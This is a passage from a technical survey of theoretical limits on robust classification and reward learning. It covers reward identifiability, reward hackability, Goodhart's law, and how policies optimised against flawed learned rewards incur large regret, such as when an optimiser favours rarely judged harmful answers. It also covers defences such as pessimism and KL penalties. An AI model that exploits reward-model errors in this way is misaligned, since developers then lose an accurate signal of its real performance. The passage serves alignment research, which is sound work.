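For linear rules, the result is stronger than the table suggests. Two linear rules whose boundaries pass through the origin at a very small angle to each other disagree on a thin double wedge between those boundaries. An adversary can reach the wedge by moving an input to the boundary, and 99 per cent of Gaussian inputs are within about 2.6 of the wedge, almost regardless of how thin it is. Unless the learner gets the direction of the boundary exactly right, its robust risk against an adversary that can move inputs that far is about 99 per cent.

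If the weights can be any real numbers, a learner will almost never get the direction exactly right. There is therefore a single fixed problem on which no amount of data makes the learner robust, although its ordinary risk falls steadily towards zero. Diochnos and colleagues mention this consequence but do not consider it realistic, because computers store numbers with finite precision. The class is then finite, so enough examples bring the error to zero.

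The number of examples this takes depends on the precision of the weights. Suppose that each of the 10,000 weights is a 16-bit whole number. Two different rules then disagree on at least 3 in 10¹⁴ Gaussian inputs, because the precision limits how close the directions of their weight vectors can be. By the bound for finite classes, about 4 × 10¹⁸ examples are enough to identify the true rule with 99 per cent probability. Nobody could collect so many, but at fixed precision the number grows only with the square of the dimension. The exponential bound requires classes whose closest members disagree on an exponentially smaller fraction of inputs as the dimension rises. Conjunctions meet this condition at any precision, because a conjunction of k − 1 bits and the same conjunction with one more bit disagree on a fraction 2^(−k) of strings.

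Errors close to a boundary also may not matter much for rewards. If a linear rule decides which of two answers is better, its boundary is where the two answers have equal true value, and an error in a very thin wedge around it puts two almost equally good answers in the wrong order. Error-region risk counts this as a full error, but the regret from it is close to zero. The bound matters more for conjunctions, where one more condition can separate a good answer from a bad one. For example, an answer that meets 19 of 20 safety requirements may be worth much less than one that meets all 20.

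Diochnos and colleagues show that, when the direction of a linear rule is drawn at random, the learner fails on at least half of all such rules. Other lower bounds of this kind often depend on a peculiar true rule that nobody would meet in practice. Their proof pairs every direction with another at a fixed tiny angle from it, and shows that the learner fails on at least one member of each pair. Which rules it fails on may depend on the learner and the sample size.

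The last theorem removes the dependence on sample size by letting the adversary delete some of the training data. The adversary deletes the examples in the region where two rules disagree. These are a tiny fraction of the data, and every remaining example has a correct label. But the learner can no longer tell the two rules apart, however much data it started with, and an adversary with a small budget can move almost every input into that region. If the region has probability 10⁻⁶ under the Gaussian distribution, the budget is again about 7.

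This seems closer to how reward data might fail than the exponential bound does. Even without an attacker, every batch of data will have the same gap if a developer discards every comparison on which judges disagree, or never shows judges answers of a certain kind.

### How concentrated real data are

The concentration argument applies to distributions that mathematicians can analyse. Diochnos and colleagues left open whether it also applies to images and speech, and other researchers have tried to measure this for images.

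*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) uses a sample of images to estimate intrinsic robustness, the highest robustness that any classifier could achieve. The method searches a chosen family of regions for one that contains at least a given share of the data and has as few other images as possible within the adversary's reach. If even the best region has nearly all the data within reach, no classifier with an error rate equal to that share can be robust. If some region has few other images within reach, a classifier could in principle make all its errors there and be robust elsewhere.

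Xiong and colleagues report in their survey that the estimated limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were well above what the best models of the time achieved. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* concludes that concentration is not the only reason classifiers are vulnerable. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) goes further, taking the same results as evidence that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability.

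The first estimates depended on the choice of regions. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) used regions with flat boundaries, which are the extreme case for Gaussian data. It needed about a tenth as many images as the earlier method and found that the data permit even more robustness than that method had indicated. It concludes that concentration of the image distribution cannot be preventing people from finding robust models.

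These findings count against applying the exponential bound to images, but they do not show that robust learning from images is easy. The 2021 method does not produce a classifier that reaches the estimated limit. A real classifier may also be unlikely to make its errors in a region far from most images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* argues that a realistic limit must account for the labels, whereas concentration depends only on the inputs. Xiong and colleagues also mention conflicting earlier work, which suggests that MNIST may be highly concentrated.

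Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, use "concentration" in a different sense, one that favors robustness. They call data concentrated if most of the probability lies in subsets that occupy very little of the input space, as photographs occupy very little of the space of all possible pixel patterns. They prove that this property determines whether a robust classifier exists. When the data lie close to a collection of low-dimensional flat subspaces, a classifier that exploits this structure can have guaranteed robustness.

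The Gaussian example suggests why fewer dimensions help. Reaching a one-in-a-million error region takes a move of 7.1 in any number of dimensions, but the typical length of an input is 100 in 10,000 dimensions and only about 4.5 in 20. If the data vary in only 20 directions and the classifier ignores the rest, the adversary has to move an input by more than its own length to reach the error region.

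All of these measurements concern images, which have an obvious measure of distance between them. Language model answers have no agreed measure of distance, and an optimiser can replace an answer entirely. For language models, it matters how probable the optimiser's final answers were under the data distribution, and the corresponding theorem for rewards is about this coverage.

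## What reward data leave open even without limit

When coverage is poor, the data seldom or never include certain inputs. Someone could in principle fill that gap by collecting judgements on those inputs, just as one labelled string with unequal first bits would have separated the two dictator rules. But if two reward functions would lead a judge to give the same verdict in every possible case, no further judgements of that kind can tell them apart.

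Ambiguity about the true reward may not matter, depending on what the reward is used for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity each kind of reward data leaves and which uses of a reward are unaffected by it. They treat a data source as a function that takes the true reward and returns the data a learner would see if the supply were unlimited. If two rewards give the same output, that source cannot distinguish them. Computing a policy from a reward is also a function, and the ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy.

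### Three states and two routes

Suppose a robot starts in state A and has to reach C, where its task ends. It can go directly or through B. The step from A to C earns a reward of 4, the step from A to B earns 0, and the step from B to C earns 10. Each step of delay halves a reward's value (a discount rate γ of 0.5), so the route through B is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, one more than the direct route.

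| Rewards | A to B | B to C | A to C | Total through B | Total direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Doubled | 0 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Shaped | 10 | −10 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 taken off every step | −4 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Doubling the rewards doubles both totals, so the better route stays the same, as it does under any positive scaling. The third row uses potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which must be zero wherever the task ends. The reward for a step from s to s′ then becomes

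R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the table, B has a potential of 20 and the other states have zero. The robot gains 10 on entering B and loses 20 on leaving it, but the loss comes one step later, so it counts half as much and cancels the gain. Both totals are therefore unchanged, although the last step now looks like a punishment.

A constant shift is riskier. Subtracting 4 from the reward at every step makes the direct route better, because the subtraction applies twice on the route through B. The shift is harmless if all routes have the same number of steps, as when a language model gives a single answer to each prompt, or if the process never ends. If the robot stayed at C for ever and lost 4 at every step there too, both routes would lose exactly 8.

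### What each kind of data leaves open

Skalse and colleagues proved results for about a dozen data sources, and the main ones are below. All the results assume unlimited data and a person whose behavior exactly matches the learner's model.

| Data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards for unreachable steps |
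| Error-free comparisons of any two pieces of behaviour | At least positive scaling; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and their zero point |
| Choices of a noisily rational demonstrator | All shaping; how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Choices of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a learner can infer the size of the difference in reward between two answers from how often the judge errs, whereas an error-free judge picks the better answer every time, however small the difference. But the learner must know how error-prone the judge is. Otherwise, a careful judge of small differences can produce the same error rates as a careless judge of large ones, and the scale of the rewards remains undetermined.

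An optimal demonstrator reveals the least about the reward. If the robot always goes through B and the learner knows the other two rewards, the learner can infer only that the step from B to C earns more than 8, which is enough to choose the right route. Skalse and colleagues find that in a fixed environment, the ambiguity left by most of these sources does not affect the optimal policy.

When outcomes are uncertain, error-free comparisons between them may not determine the best choice. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10. A coin toss between the worst and the best is worth 5 on average, so it is better than getting the middle outcome for certain. If the middle outcome were worth 9, it would be better than the coin toss. The outcomes rank in the same order in both cases, so the ranking alone doesn't determine whether the coin toss or the middle outcome is better.

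Ambiguity in the reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged can still matter if the developer does more than look for the best policy. With the usual penalty on KL divergence, doubling the learned reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient β, so the trained policy moves further from its starting point. Two rewards with the same optimal policy may also rank the other policies differently, which matters if training stops before it reaches the optimum.

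### When the environment changes

The shaped rewards in the table lead to the same choices as the original rewards only at the discount rate used to compute them. If that rate is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the route through B is worth 9 under the original rewards but 10 − 9 = 1 under the shaped ones. The direct route is still worth 4, so a robot with the shaped rewards would wrongly choose it.

Changes in what an action leads to can do much more damage. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and its reward averages 5. A demonstrator's choices depend only on that average, so rewards of 10 and 0, 5 and 5, or −90 and 100 fit those choices equally well. If the probability of the first outcome rises to 0.9, the averages become 9, 5 and −71, respectively.

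Skalse and colleagues prove in general that for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and any average value, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. This follows because each environment puts one linear equation on the rewards for the outcomes, and the equations from two different sets of probabilities always have a common solution. So a reward learned from unlimited demonstrations may carry no information about the actions whose consequences are new.

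The theorem applies only when rewards depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action. When a language model gives one answer to a prompt, the reward usually depends only on the prompt and the answer, so this ambiguity does not arise. Noisy comparisons of complete runs also avoid it, because the judge sees which outcome occurred.

### Preferences or mistakes

All of these results assume that the learner knows how a person's reward turns into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations. They assume the learner already knows the person's whole policy, so further observation cannot help.

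Suppose a person in the robot's place always takes the direct route. One explanation is that they have the original rewards but look only one step ahead, where a reward of 4 is better than 0. Another is that they plan perfectly but value the step from B at only 6. They may also have no preferences and act from habit. Or their rewards may all have the opposite sign while they always pick the worst next step. An assistant meant to help this person should send them through B under the first explanation and leave them alone under the second.

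The example generalizes to any policy and any reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and always return that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that any policy an assistant chooses has at least half the worst possible regret under some reward. The assistant cannot rule that reward out, because every reward is compatible with the behaviour.

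The usual answer to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and argue as follows.

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour determines the policy, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward. The pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy.
2. A few extra lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair. One such pair joins a planner that always returns the policy with a reward of zero everywhere. Another joins a planner that looks one step ahead with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
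3. Degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back also takes only a few lines. So for any sensible explanation, there is one of similar length in which the person wants the opposite.

They also argue that a sensible explanation is much longer than a degenerate one, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. Anchoring, for instance, seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This step is a conjecture, and it matters because a simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit. "A few extra lines" could easily add 20 bits, which would make an explanation about a million times less likely. If the shortest description of a person's behaviour uses their actual goals and reasoning, the sensible pair could be more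 likely by that much. Which pair is shorter may also depend on the programming language, much as the verdict on grue depended on the vocabulary.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own solution is to add "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. People routinely judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Skalse and colleagues show that if the learner makes the strong assumption that a person is noisily rational, demonstrations leave open only shaping and the division of reward among outcomes. But a wrong assumption leads the learner to infer the wrong preferences. A learner that assumed the short-sighted person was a perfect planner would conclude that the step from B earns at most 8, when it actually earns 10.

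Asking people for comparisons does not avoid the problem, since a comparison is also behaviour. A judge who always picks the worse answer on purpose produces the same data as an honest judge with the opposite reward. The Bradley–Terry formula excludes the first possibility by assumption, and most people would accept that. It is less helpful when judges favour longer answers, because the formula counts this as something they want, and it may be a mistake. (Whether a fact about the judges settles the matter is a separate question.)

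### When a proxy can mislead

Any reward function that differs from the true one raises the question of whether optimising it is safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a strict criterion. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average totals under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy is an improvement by one reward and a loss by the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Two cases are unhackable for dull reasons. Equivalent rewards rank all the policies in the set identically, and a trivial reward gives them all the same value.

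Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it ranks one choice above another only if the first gains at least 1 across those two rooms, and the kitchen can offset at most 1 of that gain.

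That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order.

Theorem 1 generalises this example. If a policy set contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities, then any two non-trivial unhackable rewards on it are equivalent. This is because a policy's value is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state, so policies of equal value lie on flat surfaces in the space of these visit counts. If the surfaces for two rewards are not parallel, a small step in some direction raises value under one reward and lowers it under the other. If they are parallel, the two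 rankings are identical or opposite. Restricting the set to policies that score within some margin of the best does not avoid this result, because that set also contains an open set.

With a finite set of policies, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable without being equivalent. Theorem 2 originally required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this condition is too weak and corrected the theorem: for any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, and for any reward, there is a non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent. The correction matters, for example, if the robot can only clean the attic never, half the time or always. Every non-trivial reward then ranks the three policies in that order or in reverse, so any two non-trivial rewards are either equivalent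 or hackable.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that nobody can safely optimise them, though they call their own definition arguably too strict. Under this definition, a proxy is hackable even if the two rewards disagree by only a millionth, and even if no training process would ever find the policies on which they disagree. The definition is also symmetric, so a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if it undervalues a policy that solves climate change, even though that poses little danger. More judgements can shrink the disagreement without ever making the proxy unhackable, so the theorem gives no reason to think the regret stays large.

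It also may not apply to real networks. A language model assigns probabilities to far more prompt-answer pairs than it has adjustable parameters, so training cannot make every small change to its policy. For infinite policy sets without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a simplification of the reward is unhackable and another where the same simplification fails.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of hackability, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. So a proxy is not hackable if its optimal policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy, even if that optimal policy has a large regret.

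### Errors about consequences

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theory from rewards to world models, which predict what each action leads to. Even with a perfect reward, an agent that plans with a faulty world model may prefer the worse of two policies. The paper calls two world models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On any policy set that contains an open set, any two non-trivial world models that are not equivalent are exploitable. The proof needs new methods because a policy's value is not linear in the world model, and it yields Theorem 1 on rewards as a special case. The guarantee for finite policy sets does not carry over to world models. In one example with three policies, every possible world model gives the same ranking, so all of them are equivalent.

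The paper also shows what changes if one ignores small disagreements. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest error in the model's outcome probabilities (in total variation distance), and ignore a reversal unless both models see a difference of more than ε. No reversal of that size can occur if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ [ 1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

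With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises H to 101. Under the strict definition, an imperfect model is safe on a rich policy set only if it is trivial or equivalent to the truth, but with a tolerance, finite accuracy is enough for any finite horizon.

### Qualities that nobody measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, attribute the problem to what an evaluation measures. They state five axioms and adapt Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economic model, in which employees shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

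1. The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions, K, than quality has, N.
3. The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
5. With T tools, quality has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions, where α is the share of tool pairs that interact.

Proposition 1, which they derive from the first four, is that the agent puts too little effort into unmeasured dimensions, so the outcome is worse for the developer than it could have been. Suppose two dimensions are equally important but only one is measured, and quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of effort would be best. If the agent responds half to the evaluation and half to what the developer wants, it puts 80 per cent of its effort into the measured dimension, and about 5 per cent of the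 achievable quality is lost. If it responds nine-tenths to the evaluation, that share rises to 99 per cent and the loss to about 23 per cent.

Judgements of the other dimension could change the 80 to 20 split, but more judgements of the measured dimension would not, however many were collected.

However, the axioms alone do not imply the conclusion. The proof also uses a formula for the agent's behaviour, which Wang and Huang introduce separately as a regularity assumption. The agent treats dimension i as having weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if it is measured and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it is not. Here wᵢ is the dimension's true importance, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is the agent's responsiveness to the evaluation. The formula therefore assumes the neglect of unmeasured dimensions, and the proof mainly derives the consequences for effort.

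Axiom 2 alone does not establish the conclusion. Suppose the evaluation is a single score that equals the developer's true valuation of the whole output. Axiom 2 holds because the score has one dimension and quality has many, but an agent that maximises the score does exactly what the developer wants. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. That is true, but the developer needs to control only that direction if the score is right. The conclusion therefore depends on the evaluation giving some qualities too little weight relative to others. Real reward models plausibly do this, but that is an empirical claim and does not follow from their being finite.

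Axiom 5 matters only for Proposition 2, on agents with many tools. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools give at least 5,050. A developer who can evaluate five dimensions per tool would cover up to 91 per cent of them with 10 tools and up to 10 per cent with 100. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion grows as coverage falls, but Proposition 1 does not establish this, and it can fail in their own model. Suppose there are many equally important dimensions, the same square-root rule applies, and the agent gives half its weight to the evaluation and half to the developer's real wishes. It then loses 5.1 per cent of the achievable quality when half the dimensions are measured, 3.5 per cent when a tenth are, and 0.5 per cent when a hundredth are. An evaluation that measures almost nothing has little influence, so the agent mostly follows the developer's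 real wishes. If the evaluation instead concentrates a fixed total weight on the few dimensions it measures, the loss grows, to about 80 per cent when a hundredth are measured.

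## Small reward error and large regret after optimisation

A reward learned from a finite sample has some error, even if the reward data leave no ambiguity in principle. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a small error on the data guarantees small regret. They call it an error-regret mismatch when a reward model has low average error on its data distribution but the policy optimised against it has large regret. Their results are the closest in reward learning to the theorems on robust classification.

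### One bad response in a million

In a simple example, a prompt has a million possible responses. One is worthless, with a true reward of 0, and the others have a true reward of 1. The data distribution D gives each response equal probability. The learned reward r̂ is correct for every response except the worthless one, which it scores at 1.01. Its average absolute error under D is then 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, and a test on 10,000 random responses would miss the mistake with 99 per cent probability. A policy that maximises r̂ always gives the worthless response, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. A policy that answered uniformly at random would have a regret of 10⁻⁶.

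More data would fix this case. About 4.6 million random judgements would have a 99 per cent chance of including the worthless response, and one accurate judgement of it would correct the error. But real answers are far more numerous, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words.

### Two bounds

Let ε be the average absolute error of r̂ under D, and p the smallest probability that D gives to any response. A bound on regret follows in three steps.

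1. Each response contributes its probability times its error to the average, so no single error can exceed ε/p.
2. Let a* be the best response and â the one that r̂ ranks first. Then r̂ underrates a* by at most ε/p and overrates â by at most ε/p.
3. Since r̂(â) is at least r̂(a*), the true reward of â is at most 2ε/p below that of a*.

regret ≤ 2ε/p

Both errors count towards the same average, so their sum cannot exceed ε/p, and the factor of 2 is unnecessary here. In the example, ε/p is 1.01, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be at most one ten-millionth.

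The other bound applies to a particular policy π. Its coverage ratio, C_π, is the largest value of π(a)/D(a) over all responses, or how many times more often the policy gives some response than the data do. Rewriting the policy's average error as an average over D gives

E_π |r̂ − r*| = E_D [ (π(a)/D(a)) · |r̂(a) − r*(a)| ] ≤ C_π · ε

The policy that always gives the worthless response has a coverage ratio of a million, so the bound is 1.01, which equals its error. A policy that answers at random has a ratio of 1. Jiang and Xie (2025) use this step repeatedly in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed data set without new trials.

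Coverage ratios can be enormous for language models, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens (words or pieces of words). If training doubles the probability of each of 100 tokens, the answer becomes about 10³⁰ times more likely. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) cites an early experiment by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio between the trained and the starting policy exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. At that ratio, keeping the policy's reward error below 0.1 would require an average error on the data of about one 700-billionth.

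These bounds allow r̂ to be wrong in any pattern, but knowledge about the reward can rule most patterns out. Suppose 20 yes/no features, coded as +1 and −1, describe each response, and both rewards are weighted sums of the features. There are again about a million possible responses, but r̂ cannot be wrong about just one of them. Under uniform data, its squared error at any response is at most 20 times its average squared error, so a root-mean-square error of 0.001 means an error of at most 0.0045 on any response. Jiang and Xie define coverage for such classes of reward functions by comparing errors instead of probabilities, so the data only have to cover the relevant features.

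### When a data distribution is safe

Fluri and colleagues call a data distribution D safe, for a given error ε and regret L, if every reward model with an average error of at most ε under D has only optimal policies with regret below L. They measure error as a fraction of the reward's range, and regret as a fraction of the difference in return between the best and worst policies. The results also cover multi-step tasks, where D is a distribution over state-action pairs.

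- **Theorem 3.1.** If D gives every pair a positive probability, then for every L above zero there is an ε above zero at which D is safe.
- **Proposition 3.2.** It is enough that ε < ((1 − γ)/√2) · (range J / range R) · (min D) · L. Here γ is the discount rate, range J is the difference in value between the best and the worst policy, and range R is the range of the reward.
- **Proposition 3.3.** If some policy has a regret of at least L, and D gives a total probability below ε to all the pairs that this policy visits, then D is unsafe.
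- **Corollary 3.4.** If at least 1/ε policies have a regret of at least L, and no two of them ever visit the same pair, then every data distribution is unsafe.

Proposition 3.2 is the many-step form of the bound ε/p, and Fluri and colleagues show that it is tight up to a factor of √2. The proof of Proposition 3.3 works like the million-response example. It uses a reward model that is correct except on the pairs the bad policy visits, and raises the reward on those pairs until the bad policy scores highest under the model.

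Theorem 3.1 and Proposition 3.3 differ in whether the data distribution or the error is fixed first. In Theorem 3.1, the distribution is fixed first, and a small enough error then guarantees low regret. If the set of responses is finite and the data can include all of them, a learner that keeps improving as data accumulate will eventually reach that error. So the theorem contradicts the strong conclusion that no finite amount of reward data is ever enough. In Proposition 3.3, the error is fixed first, and some distribution then permits a large regret. A low test error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret by itself, but the proposition doesn't identify a fixed problem on which more data never help.

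Choosing D well can also help more than lowering ε. If half of the data concern the worthless response, r̂ can rank it first only by overrating it, underrating all the others, or some of both. The average error is then at least 0.5, so D is safe at any ε below 0.5, even though every other response has become rarer. However, somebody must know which response needs the extra judgements. Fluri and colleagues prove that a list of linear inequalities separates safe distributions from unsafe ones (Theorem 3.5), but the coefficients depend on the true reward, which the developer is trying to learn.

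It also fails when there are many bad responses. If 100 are worthless, every distribution gives at least one of them a probability of 1 per cent or less, so no distribution is safe at ε = 0.01. Fluri and colleagues think chatbots are in this position, because a harmful answer can be written in very many styles. Their example is an answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Judges will hardly ever have seen such an answer, so a reward model could overrate it with almost no increase in test error.

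"Unsafe" means that some reward function with low error would mislead the optimiser, but the definition ignores how likely training is to produce that function. Lukas Fluri makes this caveat himself in a summary on the forum LessWrong, noting that deep learning often does better than the worst case. For example, a network that has learned to give low scores to harmful answers in ten languages may well do the same in an eleventh. The theorems neither assume this nor rule it out.

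### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Fluri and colleagues extend their results to training with a penalty for leaving the starting (reference) policy. If D covers every pair and the reward error is small enough, the trained policy is better than the reference policy (Theorem 4.1). The penalty must be continuous and lowest at the reference policy, and the reference policy must not already be optimal for the true reward with the penalty included.

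D is unsafe if it gives a probability below ε/(1 + C) to everything that some deterministic worst policy does, where C is a finite constant that depends on the task, the target L and the penalty (Theorem 4.2). In the standard method for language models, which learns from comparisons between the starting policy's answers and penalises KL divergence, the data are unsafe if every prompt has a bad answer that the starting policy gives rarely enough (Theorem 6.1).

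A KL penalty does not guarantee low regret, even when the average reward error is small. The policy that maximises E[r̂] − β · KL gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(a) · e^(r̂(a)/β), where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose π₀ is uniform over a million responses, β is 0.1, and one response has a true reward of 0 while the rest have a true reward of 1. If r̂ scores the worthless response at 2.84 and all the others correctly, the optimised policy chooses the worthless response 99 per cent of the time. The regret is then 0.99, although the average error under π₀ is only 2.84 × 10⁻⁶. Moving all the probability to one response raises the coverage ratio to a million but the KL divergence only to ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, so a moderately excessive score can outweigh the penalty.

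Capping the learned reward makes the penalty more effective. If r̂ must stay between 0 and 1, the coverage ratio cannot exceed e^(1/β). With β = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, and the worthless response gets at most about 2 per cent of the probability. With β = 0.05 the limit rises to 485 million, which is too high to give any protection here.

### Geometry and the choice of a policy

The concentration argument for classifiers also shows how a rare error can become a common one, but it relies on almost every input lying close to the error. The reward argument does not depend on distance, because a policy can give the rare response every time. Measurements that find images less concentrated than the classifier argument requires are therefore not evidence against Proposition 3.3.

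The reward argument has two further requirements. First, Theorem 6.1 requires a rare bad answer for every prompt, because an optimiser chooses responses but not prompts. If r̂ is wrong about only one prompt in a million, the regret is at most about one in a million, however large the error on that prompt. (A user who deliberately writes unusual prompts is a different adversary.) Second, r̂ must overrate a bad response by enough to rank it above the good ones.

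### Pessimism about what the data do not cover

A standard remedy for poor coverage in offline reinforcement learning is to choose by a cautious estimate instead of the best guess. Suppose judges have rated one response 1,000 times, with an average of 0.80, and a second response four times, with an average of 0.95. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95 per cent intervals of 0.80 ± 0.04 and 0.95 ± 0.68 for the true averages. A learner that goes by the averages picks the second response, while a pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the intervals, 0.76 and 0.27, and picks the first.

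Jiang and Xie describe a general version. Let F be the set of all reward functions that fit the data well enough, and let V(π) be the lowest average reward that policy π gets under any function in F. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest V.

1. If the true reward is in F, then J(π̂) is at least V(π̂).
2. By the choice of π̂, V(π̂) is at least V(π) for any other policy π.
3. If the functions in F are all within ε of the true reward on average under D, the coverage bound makes V(π) at least J(π) − C_π · ε.

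J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ C_π · ε for every policy π

The bound no longer depends on the coverage ratio of π̂. The pessimistic learner needs data that cover only one good policy, whereas an ordinary learner's data must cover every policy it might choose, including those that look good only by mistake.

Pessimistic learning solves the million-response example with the same data and the same flawed r̂. Let F contain every function within 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ of r̂ on average. For any single response, some function in F scores it at about zero, so a policy that always gives that response has a V of about zero. But no function in F puts the average score over all responses more than about 10⁻⁶ below the average under r̂. The pessimistic learner therefore answers at random, and its regret is 10⁻⁶. F still contains a vast number of functions and the search over policies is as strong as before, so the earlier failure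 came from optimising one function in F, r̂, as if it were the true reward.

In practice, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, algorithms often subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value in proportion to its uncertainty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic, and reports good policies without any further penalty. Its guarantee assumes that the true reward is in the function class F, which corresponds to step 1 above. If every function in F shares a mistake, such as overrating long answers, pessimism does not correct it.

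A pessimistic learner also avoids answers unlike those in the data, whether good or bad, so it will miss the best answers if the judges never saw any of that kind. Some of this loss is unavoidable. For tasks with a linear structure, Jin, Yang and Wang proved in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) that no method can do better than pessimism from the same data, up to factors of the dimension and the number of steps.

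### From unavoidable error to a general limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a much broader conclusion from the fact that learned objectives always contain some error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. A trained model always falls short of its stated objective, for three reasons. The class of models may not contain the best function (approximation error), the data are finite (estimation error), and training stops before it finds the best fit (optimisation error).
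2. The stated objective also differs from what the developer wants, because nobody can write out human preferences in full.
3. Under strong optimisation, such a gap can make the true goal fall while the measure rises. Whether it does depends on how common extreme gaps are.
4. Nobody can find this out in advance, and the gap can grow in the many directions that the measure leaves open. The harmful case is therefore a "plausible default".
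5. Since nobody can locate the turning point beforehand either, general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

Step 1 contains a small mistake. Maier and colleagues state that each of the three errors is at least zero, but optimisation error can be negative because they measure it on the real distribution, where a model whose training stopped early can outperform the best fit to the sample. The total error still cannot be negative, and it is presumably above zero in practice.

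But this shows only that the learned objective is not exactly right. If r̂ is within 0.001 of the true reward on every response, regret is at most 0.002, no matter how strong the search. In the million-response example, the average error is one in a million, yet regret is as large as possible. We can therefore infer very little about regret from the existence of an error unless we also know its size, its location and the policy's coverage.

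Step 3 relies on El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, and on Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Both treat the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and work out what happens to the goal as one selects for ever higher values of the measure. The outcomes differ widely:

| Goal | Discrepancy | Effect of strong selection on the goal |
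|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential, 0.01 on average, independent of the goal | Rises from an average of 0.5 to 0.99 and stays there |
| Normal | Normal, with a quarter of the goal's variance, independent | Keeps rising, at about 80% of the measure's threshold |
| Exponential, 1 on average | Heavy-tailed, and largest where the goal is smallest | Falls towards 0 |

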